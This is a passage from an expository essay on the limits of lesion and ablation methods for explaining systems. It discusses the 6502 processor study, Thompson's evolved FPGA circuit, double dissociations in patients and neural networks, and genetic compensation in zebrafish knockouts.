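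This is a modest success, because the clock and the read-write line are real and the analysis recovered them from activity alone. It doesn't show what the processor does with the data it reads. Recognising the recovered signals also required a list of 25 known ones. Comparing six signals with 25 makes 150 comparisons, and the paper shows the most interpretable ones. Someone studying a brain would have to guess what six unlabelled curves represented. In a post whose opening appears in Improbable Research's *How well scientists understand how to figure out how the brain works* (2016), Fleming judged most of the analyses either downright misleading or trivial. That seems fair for the tuning curves and the clock, but the map of influences is harder to classify because it was partly right.

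### Was it a fair test?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT in 2015, some people told him they had thought of the same idea ten years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man (Science News, *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*). The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thought the paper said what most thoughtful people in the field already believed.

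The easiest criticism of the experiment is that starting a game involves many kinds of operation, which makes it a poor test of what any one part does. Jonas and Kording agree, and say that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. This would not be hard to arrange. One short program could repeat only addition, and another only a logical operation that involves no carrying. Transistors that only the first program needed would mostly belong to the adder or to the circuits that switch it on. Finding them would locate addition on the chip without explaining how the chip adds.

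Jonas and Kording kept to whole games, and point out that biologists have no comparable way to make an animal run simpler code. But biologists can make more informative comparisons than one between three games that all have to start up. A reader who asked Jonas and Kording questions gave the example of damage to a monkey's brain that impairs reaching but not grasping. Comparing the two actions rules out much of what they have in common, such as seeing the object and wanting it, as the source of the impairment. The chip results are a good reason to distrust a lesion study that scores one complicated behaviour, but a weaker reason to distrust one that compares two similar behaviours.

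Another complaint is that Jonas and Kording applied the methods without any hypothesis about what the chip might contain. Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing, told Communications of the ACM that just because a few neuroscientists failed to work out a processor doesn't mean a whole field will fail to work out the brain, given decades of work and its own tools and theories. He compared neuroscience to astronomy when astronomers had plenty of data on the planets but did not know why the planets moved as they did. Kepler found laws that described the motion, and Newton later explained it.

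Jonas and Kording accept much of this. They describe their own approach as a "naïve use" of the methods, and say that if they had known the chip had adders they could have searched for them. But they doubt that guessing and testing will be enough for the brain, because the number of possible models is enormous and, unless the brain is simple, the search may never find the right one. It's hard to say how much theory would have helped with the 6502, because the only people doing the analysis already knew the answer. An analysis by someone who understood computation in general but had never seen a processor would have been a better test.

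A single transistor may also be too small a unit. Jonas and Kording concede that disabling something larger, such as the separate chip that generates the Atari's graphics, might roughly separate one function from another. They deny that this would amount to understanding, and rightly regard localisation at any scale as only a first step. That step can still be useful, because an investigator who learned that one chip makes the picture and another runs the program would know where to look next, something they could not learn from the 186 transistors.

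The most fundamental objection is that a processor is a different kind of thing from a brain. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute told Science News that any number of programs can run on the same processor, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware", and the hardware changes whenever the brain learns. On this view, the search for a transistor specific to Donkey Kong was bound to fail, because designers made the chip's parts to serve every program. Brains may have parts that serve only one task, and lesioning such a part might correctly identify what it does. Jonas and Kording grant that a large mammalian brain has far more functional specialisation than the chip. But they warn that the apparent modularity of brain areas may be an illusion, since researchers who look closely at an area often find cells that respond in very different ways.

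The 6502 does have parts specialised for adding, storing and decoding, but the lesion experiments didn't identify them because the only behaviours tested were games. Neuroscientists face the same risk whenever they choose a task, because they don't know in advance which tasks correspond to specialised parts of the brain, or whether any do.

Sejnowski also pointed out that brains have far more redundancy. This makes lesions in brains harder to interpret, but another difference makes them more informative. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, notes that losing a few neurons tends to alter an animal's behaviour slightly, while losing a transistor either crashes the game or does nothing visible. He describes an experiment in which Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons in larval zebrafish. Some lesions made the fish swim less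 vigorously, as expected. Another, in an area that researchers thought important for swimming, made the fish swim more often. Such a result at least gives the experimenter the direction and size of an effect to explain.

Jonas and Kording answer all of these objections by pointing out that the chip is smaller than a brain, has one type of transistor and no randomness, and is accessible to an experimenter in every part. If the methods can't cope with the chip, they argue, there is little reason to expect them to work on a brain. But they also urge scepticism about generalising from processors to brains, and rightly, because a method can suit a complicated system and fail on a simpler one. For example, averaging over a region is reasonable if neighbouring cells do similar work and what matters is how many of them are active. In a processor, switching one wire out of eight can turn the number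 1 into 129, but would hardly change the average. The study shows that these methods can produce convincing but meaningless results, though it can't show how often they do so in brains.

### Checking methods against a known answer

Jonas and Kording want neuroscientists to try their methods first on systems whose workings are already known. A simulated processor can supply as much data as anyone needs, and researchers can check whether a method finds its known modules. They can't check a method this way on a brain. Jonas and Kording suggest experiments that isolate one computation, theories that indicate what to look for, and analyses that search for hierarchy or combine data from several processors. They also warn against overfitting, since a method adjusted until it finds adders in the 6502 may not work on anything else. In the question-and-answer session, Jonas added that researchers need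 quicker experiments so they can reject wrong hypotheses sooner. He told Communications of the ACM that he hoped to extend the work to much larger designs, such as Berkeley's RISC-V.

Their study would have been a better model for this if it had set a pass mark. They say the results "stayed well short" of a satisfying understanding, and few readers would disagree, but they didn't score them. They could have counted the correct arrows in the map of influences, or asked an analyst to predict the effect of a lesion that no one had yet made. Researchers could then use the score to show that a later method had done better.

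Benster proposes a better way to study the same chip, though only as a thought experiment: controlling the parts directly instead of breaking them or recording their activity. An experimenter who varied the voltages on one transistor would soon learn that it was a switch. The experimenter would then control a handful of transistors at once to identify the logic gates, then an adder, and so on up to the whole processor, using the wiring diagram to fit the modules together.

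This plan is practical as long as the pieces are small. A gate with two inputs has only four combinations to test, and a full adder has eight. An eight-column adder has 17 inputs, counting the incoming carry, so it has 131,072 combinations, which a computer can test quickly. But the 6502's registers hold more than 50 binary digits, so they can be in over a million billion states, and no one could test the whole chip that way. The experimenter has to divide it into modules first, and cutting through the middle of an adder would give a fragment with no obvious function. Engineers know where to cut because other engineers designed the modules. Benster says that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the processor's.

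## An electronic circuit that evolved without a designer

The engineers who designed the 6502 divided it into modules, and Jonas and Kording judged each analysis by whether it led towards those modules. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, produced a circuit that nobody had divided into modules. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how a computer program bred the circuit by trial and error on a real chip until it could tell two tones apart. The device was made of manufactured parts and Thompson knew the setting of every switch in it, but he did not know how it worked.

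### Breeding a circuit

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, the Xilinx XC6216. It has 4,096 cells in a square grid, and an on-chip memory determines what each cell does. A cell can compute any logical function of two inputs, such as AND or OR. It takes its inputs from its four neighbours, and on each side it sends out either its own result or a signal that is passing through. Writing new bits to the memory turns the chip into a different circuit. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) point out in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* that the manufacturer published what each bit controls, which was unusual for such chips.

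Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid. Specifying a circuit there takes 1,800 bits, so the number of possible settings has 542 digits. He wanted a circuit that would hold its output at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 for the other. The tones were 1 kHz and 10 kHz square waves, which alternate abruptly between a high and a low voltage.

A clock would make this easy, because the circuit could count ticks during each cycle of the tone. Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task was impossible. A signal crosses a cell in less than five nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so even a path through all 100 cells takes at most half a microsecond. A cycle lasts about 100 microseconds for the faster tone and about 1,000 for the slower one.

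The program started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each string onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and recorded the average output voltage. The score depended on the difference between the averages for the two tones, regardless of which was higher. To make the next generation, the program copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents picked at random, with higher-scoring strings more likely to be picked. It usually spliced two parents together, and it flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string. After 5,000 generations it had run 250,000 tests of five seconds each, which took most of the experiment's two to three weeks.

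The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one more or less copied the input to the output. By generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, but the waveforms were very odd. Thompson thought those at generation 2,550 would seem absurd to a digital designer. The last visible faults disappeared around generation 4,100.

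The waveforms were odd because the program did not have to follow the rules that make a chip digital. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies strongly, so its output normally moves quickly to one of two extremes, which engineers call 0 and 1. To make sure the output reaches an extreme, engineers let a signal loop back to the gate it came from only at set moments, usually the ticks of a clock. Thompson's final circuit has many loops and no clock, so its gates need not behave like logic gates.

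### Clamping the cells

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced the wires backwards from the output. Only about half of the cells and wires had a path to it. He then ablated cells by clamping them, fixing each one's result at 0 or 1. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it and tested the circuit. If the circuit did worse, the program released the clamp. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another cell.

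Because the clamps accumulated, two cells that backed each other up could not both look idle, unlike two such transistors in the 6502 study. The search order would determine which of the two cells was listed as necessary, so it is reassuring that Thompson ran the search several times.

The search could still miss small effects. Clamping any one of certain cells in the top-left corner lowered the score by less than the test could detect, but the loss was obvious once the program had clamped all of them. To decide whether such cells mattered, Thompson watched the output on an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for stray spikes.

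In the end he could clamp 68 cells at once without harming the circuit, which left 32 that mattered. Some of the 32 had no path to the output. Clamping one of these, in the top-left corner, caused only stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping another, at the bottom right, did severe damage, although none of its neighbours used its result. Two signals that the circuit needed passed through that cell, but the clamp did not change their routes.

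According to the wiring diagram, these clamps should have done nothing. Thompson suggested, but did not test, two ways the cells might affect their neighbours. All the cells share power-supply wiring, so activity in one could slightly disturb the voltage that reaches the next. Or a changing voltage in one wire could induce a small voltage in a wire beside it.

Clamping may also change more than the cell's output. It holds the output constant by resetting switches inside the cell, which might alter the electrical properties of the wires running through or past it. If so, it would break Woodward's rule that an intervention must not act by a route that bypasses its target. Clamping can't distinguish an unconnected cell that contributes through its activity from an inert one that disrupts the circuit only when an experimenter reconfigures it.

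### Timing a pulse while at rest

A list of 32 cells did not explain how gates that react in nanoseconds could measure intervals thousands of times longer. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later studied the circuit again using a wider range of methods.

They began by assuming that every cell was an ordinary logic gate, and redrew the circuit as a logic diagram with three parts, A, B and C. An OR gate with one input at 1 outputs 1 whatever its other input is, so it can block a signal travelling round a loop. In the diagram, a cascade of such gates broke every loop in A and B whenever the tone was high, so everything in those two parts should settle within 20 nanoseconds and stay still until the tone went low. Part C contained a loop that held the output steady.

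Next they tried inputs that the program had never used. A single high pulse of 50 microseconds, half a cycle of the faster tone, switched the output to high. A single pulse of 500 microseconds switched it back to low. The gap between pulses made no difference as long as it lasted at least 200 nanoseconds. The circuit was therefore measuring how long each pulse lasted, and its output settled within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. But the logic diagram implied that nothing happened in the circuit during the pulse.

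Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity. This type of chip uses more power when its internal voltages are changing, but during a pulse its power consumption fell to the resting level. They also routed internal signals to an external pin, one at a time. This sometimes changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it working, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was telling pulses apart, and saw no activity. Finally, they built a detector from two cells on the chip to look for signals too brief to show up at the pin, and it detected none.

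Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, complained that test equipment could reach only a small region of a chip like Thompson's. Simulation did not solve this problem. Thompson and Layzell simulated the circuit from its wiring diagram with many different delays and stray capacitances, but the simulation never told the tones apart, which was the circuit's only purpose. A copy they built from separate small chips also failed. By contrast, a simulation based on the 6502's wiring diagram can run Donkey Kong.

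Thompson and Layzell found further evidence in the circuit's ancestors. They identified the first circuit in the run that responded to the tone's frequency. After a pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as which neighbour supplied an input that a cell didn't use.

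By the end, Thompson and Layzell could explain most of what happened after a pulse. Part A starts to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation differ according to the pulse's length. Parts B and C turn that difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell did reproduce this step in simulation, and it depends on precise delays in the connections from A to B and C. The unconnected cells all lie on or beside those connections, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells on the chip. Thompson and Layzell concluded that these cells fine-tune the delays. This is a good explanation, but the simulation shows only that altered delays would be enough to cause the symptoms. It doesn't show whether the power wiring, coupling between wires or something else alters them.

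They did not find out how a long pulse changes the state of part A. They ruled out circulating signals, heating of the chip by its own activity, and metastability, in which a gate lingers between 0 and 1. They guessed that an unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

### What the diagram left out

The manufacturer's documentation correctly describes what the cells do when an engineer follows the rules of digital design. Under those rules, stray capacitance and slight variations in delay hardly ever matter, because every gate has settled before anything uses its output. Thompson's program scored circuits only by their output voltage, so anything in the silicon that affected the voltage could become part of the mechanism. Someone who assumed the wiring diagram showed every interaction would have looked for the timer among the connections and not found it.

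Clamping improved on the diagram in one respect, because it picked out cells that tracing the wires had ruled out. But an experimenter can clamp only listed parts. If the timer is a stray capacitance, it is not a cell, and no combination of clamped cells would have identified it. The clues came from unusual inputs, power measurements, copies of the circuit that failed, and the circuit's ancestors.

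A circuit with unclocked loops can run normally for a long time and then suddenly change its behaviour, and a five-second test would probably miss this. Thompson and Layzell used their analysis to argue that such a failure was very unlikely here, because the whole circuit returns to the same fixed logic state every time the tone goes high. They could make this prediction about untested conditions without knowing what the timer was. However, the timer must lie outside that logic state, because it carries information about the pulse while the logic stays still, so resetting the gates doesn't guarantee that the timer will work reliably for years.

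### Other places and temperatures

The circuit relied on physical details, but its timing effect is very unlikely to be specific to one patch of silicon, even if the effect's fine adjustment is. Thompson loaded all 50 circuits of the final generation into a different region of the same chip. The original best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another circuit came within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original best circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model than on the first.

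Changing the temperature revealed more about how the circuit worked. During the run, the chip's case had stayed within about five degrees of 31 °C. Thompson warmed it to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. The circuit still largely worked, but heat raised the frequency at which it separated high tones from low ones, and cold lowered it. A digital circuit usually works unchanged until it nears its limit and then fails abruptly. A gradual drift suggests a timer based on resistance, capacitance or delay, all of which vary with temperature. *The Evolved Radio* points out that circuits tested on real hardware can exploit constant features of their surroundings that the experimenter never specified.

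Whitley and colleagues, using a modern chip model, found a stronger dependence on the individual chip. They first loaded a simple hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model, and its frequency varied from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, or about 6%. They then tested an oscillator that had evolved on one chip on three others. It produced nothing on two and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. But this circuit was different from Thompson's and unsteady even on its original chip, so the result doesn't show how his would have fared.

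Evolving circuits on one chip at one temperature does not select for circuits that work on other chips or at other temperatures. Thompson therefore proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) presented a smaller version of this test. According to *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design* (Silva and Floriano, 2009), the program tested each circuit on four chips and counted only the worst of the four scores. The resulting circuit told the same two tones apart almost perfectly, even when the temperature varied. Some of its cells stored values in time with a clock, as cells in an engineer's design would.

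This gives some support to the view that selection under varied conditions produces more conventional circuits. But Thompson and Layzell had also provided a clock that each cell could use or not, so the varied conditions may not be why the circuit had clocked cells. And according to Silva and Floriano, nobody could explain exactly why the circuit worked. Counting only the worst of four scores discourages a circuit from relying on a quirk of one chip, but not on a quirk that all four chips share.

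## Damaged brains and deleted genes

Brains and genomes, like Thompson's circuit, had no designer, so there are no plans to consult. They are also harder to experiment on. Thompson could clamp a cell of his chip, test the circuit and release the clamp, but researchers who study patients have to work with whatever injuries strokes, surgery and accidents cause. A brain also keeps changing after an injury, and an embryo that lacks a gene may develop differently from the start. Neuropsychologists and geneticists have still found ways to draw conclusions, though some are less reliable than they once seemed.

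### Two patients with opposite losses

Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. In 1955 the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber pointed out that even if a patient with this damage can still tell things apart by touch, this does not show that the temporal lobes are specifically for vision. They might serve both senses, with vision more vulnerable to the damage. Better evidence would be a second patient, injured somewhere else, who fails the test of touch but passes the test of vision. Teuber called this combination a double dissociation. In general, one patient loses ability X and keeps Y, another loses Y and keeps X, and the investigator infers two separate mechanisms. The second patient matters because, if Y were merely the easier task, nobody should fail at Y while managing X.

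Teuber's phrase "conclusive proof" was too strong. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) defends the method as ordinary inference to the best explanation, in which a pattern of losses can favour one theory over another without ruling out every alternative.

Studies of patients with brain damage have helped psychologists correct a theory of memory. In the 1960s most psychologists thought that information reached long-term memory only through short-term memory. After surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes, the patient HM could not commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits in order. The theory could explain this, because long-term memory might need everything that short-term memory needs and something more. Another patient, KF, had a severe head injury. When he heard two digits he could recall only the first, yet he learned new pairs of words normally.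 When Elizabeth Warrington described KF to her colleague Tim Shallice, he told her that such a case was theoretically impossible. Psychologists came to favour models in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken digits and words.

A man known as GR, who had a missile wound to the head, read "daughter" aloud as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". He evidently understood some of each word's meaning without first turning it into sound, although the leading theory at the time was that readers had to do so.

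In both cases psychologists already had a theory that ruled the pattern out, so one carefully tested patient was enough to challenge it, and they did not have to say what the missing tissue did. Chater, who denies that double dissociations reliably reveal the structure of the mind, agrees that even a single dissociation can be a problem for a particular model. His example is a patient who can read whole words but not invented ones.

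### One damaged system that looks like two

Inferring two mechanisms from two patients with opposite deficits is riskier, because damage to a single system could produce both patterns. Suppose one system performs both X and Y. As the damage increases, scores on Y fall steadily, while scores on X hold up well under mild damage and then collapse.

| | Score on X | Score on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, 30% of the system lost | 95 | 70 |
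| Patient B, 80% of the system lost | 5 | 20 |

Two patients can appear to show a double dissociation even when the tasks depend on a single system and the patients differ only in how much of it they have lost. Patient A may be much better at task X than at task Y, and patient B better at Y than at X, while A outscores B on both. An investigator who looked at each patient separately could report a double dissociation. Shallice calls this a resource artefact. His stricter test compares the patients with each other, requiring A to do better than B on X and B to do better than A on Y. One system with one kind of resource can't pass this test as long as further damage never improves a score, because the patient with more of the resource left will do at least as well on both tasks.

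Some systems pass the stricter test without having a separate mechanism for each ability. Shallice gives the example of two people with blind patches in different places. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other has the reverse. The cells that cover the two places do the same job, so it would be odd to call them different mechanisms. A system can also pass the test if it has two parts that both contribute to both tasks, but X depends more on the first part and Y on the second.

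### Concrete and abstract words

In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), the psychologist David Plaut found this last arrangement in an artificial neural network that he and Shallice had trained to pronounce written words by way of their meanings. The spelling of a word activates a layer of intermediate units. These activate some of 98 units that each stand for a feature of meaning, such as "soft" or "has legs", and that lead in turn to units for speech sounds. Ten "clean-up" units exchange signals with the meaning units and pull a roughly correct meaning towards the exact one. The network learned 20 concrete words and 20 abstract ones, in pairs that differed by a letter, such as "tart" and "tact". The concrete words averaged 18.2 features of meaning and the abstract words 4.7.

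In the first tests of this network, after 20% of the connections from the spelling units to the intermediate units were removed, it could pronounce 53% of the concrete words and 25% of the abstract ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units reversed the advantage for concrete words, and the network could pronounce 28% of them and 43% of the abstract ones. Each figure is an average over 50 random lesions. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) compares the network with two patients. PW could read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words, while CAV could read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones.

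The network's averages pass Shallice's stricter test, because the network reads concrete words better after one lesion than after the other, and the reverse is true of abstract words. Yet both kinds of word use both sets of connections, and no part of the network is reserved for either kind. A concrete word has many features, so the clean-up units can often repair its meaning when damage earlier in the network has garbled it. An abstract word gets less of this help and depends more on the direct path from its spelling.

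Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module", which he would rather everyone avoided. He is not surprised that damaging the two sites has opposite effects, because they contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees. He also gives the traditional inference a limited defence. In small networks, a single unit can matter so much that removing it produces dissociations in arbitrary directions. In his simulations with Chater, these double dissociations disappeared once the networks had enough units, often tens or hundreds of times the minimum needed for the task. The larger networks showed only a one-way effect, in which items that followed a regular pattern survived damage better than exceptions. A large network can still produce a double dissociation if the exceptions are much more common than the regular items. Plaut's groups of ten units were small by this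 standard, although Bullinaria does not blame the result on their size.

An investigator could correctly conclude that the network has at least two parts on which concrete and abstract words depend unequally, but would be wrong to conclude that it has a separate mechanism for each kind of word, whatever the two sites are called. A double dissociation of this kind usually supports only the first, weaker conclusion. Chater and Ganis (1991) argue that even in a modular system, the usual reading of a double dissociation may be entirely wrong about what the modules are.

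Plaut's second worry concerns studies of single patients, because random lesions at either site could produce either deficit, even when the lesions were the same size. Juola and Plunkett make a related argument in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000). Their network had only one route, and they regard its apparent double dissociations as the two tails of a bell curve. If the difference between patients' scores on X and Y varied by chance around zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points, then among 1,000 patients about 23 would do at least 20 points better on X, and about 23 would do that much better on Y. Reporting only those 46 would make chance variation look like evidence of two mechanisms. A striking case is therefore more informative when the investigators also report how many unremarkable patients they examined.

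### Do the undamaged parts carry on as before?

These inferences also depend on how the undamaged parts behave after the injury. Neuropsychologists generally assume that those parts go on working as before, which Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, calls the locality assumption. She argues that it is probably false in general because the brain's parts interact too much. Gregory had made a similar objection with his example of the howling radio. Farah went further by reinterpreting three impairments without the assumption: loss of knowledge about living things, difficulty in disengaging visual attention, and loss of conscious face recognition.

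She discusses patients who lose knowledge of animals but still know tools fairly well. They do badly on questions about what animals do as well as on questions about what animals look like. If the undamaged parts of the brain are working normally, this pattern suggests that the brain has a separate store for living things. But the pattern could also arise if the brain has one store for what things look like and another for what they do or are used for, and each store helps to activate the other. People know animals mostly by their appearance, so damage to the visual store would affect animals more than tools. The second store, though intact, would then lose much of the support it needs to retrieve facts about animals, and the patient would fail both kinds of question.

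One reply, *local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), accepts much of this but argues that one can give up locality without accepting Farah's view that the brain spreads each piece of knowledge over many units. It adds that many neuropsychologists had already stopped relying on the assumption. The title of Plaut's reply states a different objection: *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption* (1994). Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, ask how Farah's own computer models violate the assumption at all.

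After a lesion, each surviving unit in an artificial network still applies the same rule to its inputs, and in that sense locality holds. But its inputs have changed, so its output may be quite different. An investigator sees only the patient's behaviour, which depends on those outputs, so the inference from behaviour can still be wrong even if the rules are unchanged.

In *Neuropsychological inference using a microphrenological approach does not need a locality assumption*, Crusio (1997) finds Farah's case convincing but complains that she offers no alternative to the research strategy she criticises. He proposes studying natural differences in anatomy and behaviour between individuals, together with genetic methods. This would avoid the shock of an injury, though whatever causes the anatomical differences might also affect behaviour in other ways.

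### Silencing a region and removing it

Experiments on animals can test the locality assumption directly, because an experimenter can silence a region briefly or remove it permanently. If the other regions kept working as before, both methods should produce the same result. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found that the results differed.

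The first experiments used rats that had learned a lever-pressing task. Injecting the motor cortex with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, severely disrupted the learned movements. Yet rats with permanently lesioned motor cortex recovered the skill without retraining. The team also impaired performance by inserting light-sensitive proteins into the motor cortex and using light to make the neurons fire, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*.

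Otchy and colleagues then studied zebra finches, which learn a courtship song early in life. Silencing a brain region called Nif with the drug muscimol degraded the song, but birds with permanent lesions of Nif recovered it. They traced the recovery to HVC, a region that receives signals from Nif and helps to control the song. Silencing Nif disturbed HVC at once, but after a permanent lesion, HVC recovered within days, and the song recovered with it. The researchers think the neurons in HVC adjusted themselves back towards their usual level of activity.

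On this reading, HVC lost its usual input and worked badly until it adapted. Brief silencing ends before HVC can adapt, so it makes Nif look essential. Nif may instead contribute to the song, with other regions taking over its job after it is lost. The recordings from HVC favour the first reading for the birds, and the recovery shows at least that the brain must hold what it needs for the song outside Nif. The evidence is weaker for the rats, because only the bird experiments traced the disturbance to a downstream region. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist who was not involved, said in The Scientist's *Complications of Brain Manipulations* that people could have suspected such effects at a distance but that nobody had shown them so explicitly.

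Permanent lesions do not always give a more accurate answer than temporary ones. Both the frontal eye field, in the cortex, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, can drive rapid eye movements. According to *Methods matter*, a review of these techniques, an animal that permanently loses one of them has only temporary trouble moving its eyes, but an animal that loses both has lasting trouble. Someone who removed only the frontal eye field and waited until the animal recovered would wrongly conclude that it had nothing to do with eye movements.

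Animals can also recover from damage to a circuit that definitely matters. Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023), in *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, permanently silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in a circuit that zebra finches need for singing. The song was badly disrupted for about two months and then recovered, although the neurons were still silent and the circuit's activity was only partly back to normal. The birds had found a way to sing without those neurons, so their recovery does not show that the neurons had been idle before.

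An early test may therefore attribute to a region the effects of temporary disruption in neighbouring regions, and a late one may miss a contribution that other regions have since replaced. It helps to run both tests and record from downstream regions in between, as Otchy and colleagues did in the finches. The choice of area to silence also affects the result. According to *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on hearing, silencing too large an area exaggerates a region's role, while sparing part of the region can hide it.

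### Removing parts in combination

The eye-movement case suggests removing parts in combination as well as one at a time. Fakhar and Hilgetag did this with their network that played Space Invaders, and they point out that a double dissociation is still a set of single lesions considered separately. Cutting neuron 0's loop was the most damaging single cut, but the network's play recovered when they also cut the input that the loop normally counteracts. Single lesions would not have revealed this, because cutting the input alone did almost nothing. When a second lesion reverses some or all of the harm done by the first, neuroscientists call it the Sprague effect, which was first described in cats.

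This method can require many more experiments. Testing 19 neurons one at a time takes 19 damaged networks, while testing them in 1,000 sampled orderings could take up to 19,000. For pairs of connections, the sample had to be cut to 100 orderings, which made the estimates less certain. With permanent lesions in animals, each combination would also need a new animal.

*Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* (2025) applies the same method to patients, dividing the brain into 150 areas plus a region for everything else. The 150 areas alone can be damaged or undamaged in about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ combinations, so researchers have to estimate each area's contribution from the combinations that strokes happen to cause. Strokes often damage neighbouring areas together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

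Testing more combinations of lesions also won't account for adaptation. Fakhar and Hilgetag kept the network's remaining connections fixed after every lesion, so nothing could adapt. In an animal, each combination might give one result on the first day and another a month later.

### Deletions that seem to do nothing

Geneticists have much better control over what they remove. In 2002 a consortium released a collection of yeast strains, each with exactly one gene deleted. *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome* credits the collection with allowing researchers to screen nearly every measurable aspect of yeast biology. But about 80% of the deletions have no obvious effect when the yeast grows in a rich laboratory medium. A deletion can go unnoticed because another gene does the same job, because the organism compensates by changing the activity of other genes, or because nothing in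 the test requires the gene.

An animal can have a gene capable of replacing a broken one without using it as a replacement. Zebrafish are especially likely to have spare genes, because an ancestor duplicated its whole genome. One pair, *smyd1a* and *smyd1b*, is active in muscle. *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* describes how fish without a working *smyd1b* develop muscle disease, which researchers can prevent by forcing the fish to make more *smyd1a*. The fish do not increase *smyd1a* on their own, so it does not compensate for the lost gene, even though the two genes overlap in what they can do.

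In 2015, Andrea Rossi and colleagues found evidence of compensation by disabling *egfl7*, a zebrafish gene that helps to build blood vessels, in two ways. In some fish, they mutated the gene itself. In others, they left it intact and used a synthetic molecule called a morpholino to block its messenger RNA, the copy of the gene that a cell uses as instructions for making a protein. Geneticists call this second method a knockdown. The mutants had no obvious defects, but the knockdown fish had severely malformed blood vessels. *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* reports that related genes, the emilins, were more active in the mutants but not in the knockdown fish. It describes the same contrast for a muscle gene, *actc1b*, whose mutants have very mild defects and make more of a similar protein.

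Many biologists explained such mismatches more simply, by pointing out that morpholinos can be toxic or can block the wrong genes. A third possibility is that the mutants still make a little working protein. Injecting the morpholino into the mutants can help distinguish these explanations. If the morpholino is toxic or blocks other genes, it should harm the mutants as much as normal fish. If the mutants are surviving on a little remaining protein, blocking its production should harm them too. But if they have compensated for the lost gene, they should mostly be protected, because the morpholino has nothing left to block. Rossi and colleagues found that *egfl7* mutants were less sensitive than normal fish. *tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis* reports the same result for another gene, with certain arteries growing longer in injected mutants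 than in injected normal embryos. The experimenters kept the dose low enough to avoid a significant rise in p53, a common sign that a morpholino is toxic.

Without a test of this kind, a mismatch proves little. *Systematic genome editing of the genes on zebrafish Chromosome 1 by CRISPR/Cas9* found that fish with a mutated *dpy30* gene lacked the blood-cell defects published for the knockdown. The mutants may have compensated, or the published defects may have been an artefact. Increased activity in other genes does not prove compensation either. Zebrafish lacking three genes thought to be important for reproduction still breed normally. *Facing the Challenges of Neuropeptide Gene Knockouts* reports that three other genes were more active in their brains, by 1.2 to 1.4 times in most cases and 2.7 times in one, but that conclusive evidence of compensation is lacking. A better test would be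 to disable the more active genes as well and see whether the fish stop breeding.

### What sets off the compensation

*Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) traces reports of compensation for a deleted gene back to work on yeast in 1969, and describes the mechanisms as still poorly understood. The zebrafish results were puzzling because the mutants and the knockdown fish both lacked the protein, but only the mutants compensated. If losing the protein triggered compensation, the knockdown fish should have compensated too.

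The leading explanation is that faulty messenger RNA triggers the compensation. Many mutations put a premature "stop" signal in the message. Cells detect and destroy such messages, which somehow increases the activity of related genes. A morpholino blocks normal messages without creating faulty ones, so it does not set off this response. If this explanation is right, a mutation that stops the cell from copying the gene into RNA at all should remove the protein without causing compensation. In 2019 a team that included El-Brolosy and Stainier confirmed this in zebrafish and mice, and found that such mutants had more severe defects than mutants that made and destroyed a faulty message.

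*Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* (2024) describes a possible next step, in which Upf3b, a protein that helps destroy faulty messages, interacts with a group of proteins called COMPASS. This group chemically marks the packaging of DNA and makes the compensating genes more active. The response is inconsistent, and in some mutants it appears in older fish but not in younger ones. The explanation also doesn't cover every kind of compensation, because an organism can react to the loss of the mutated gene's protein as well.

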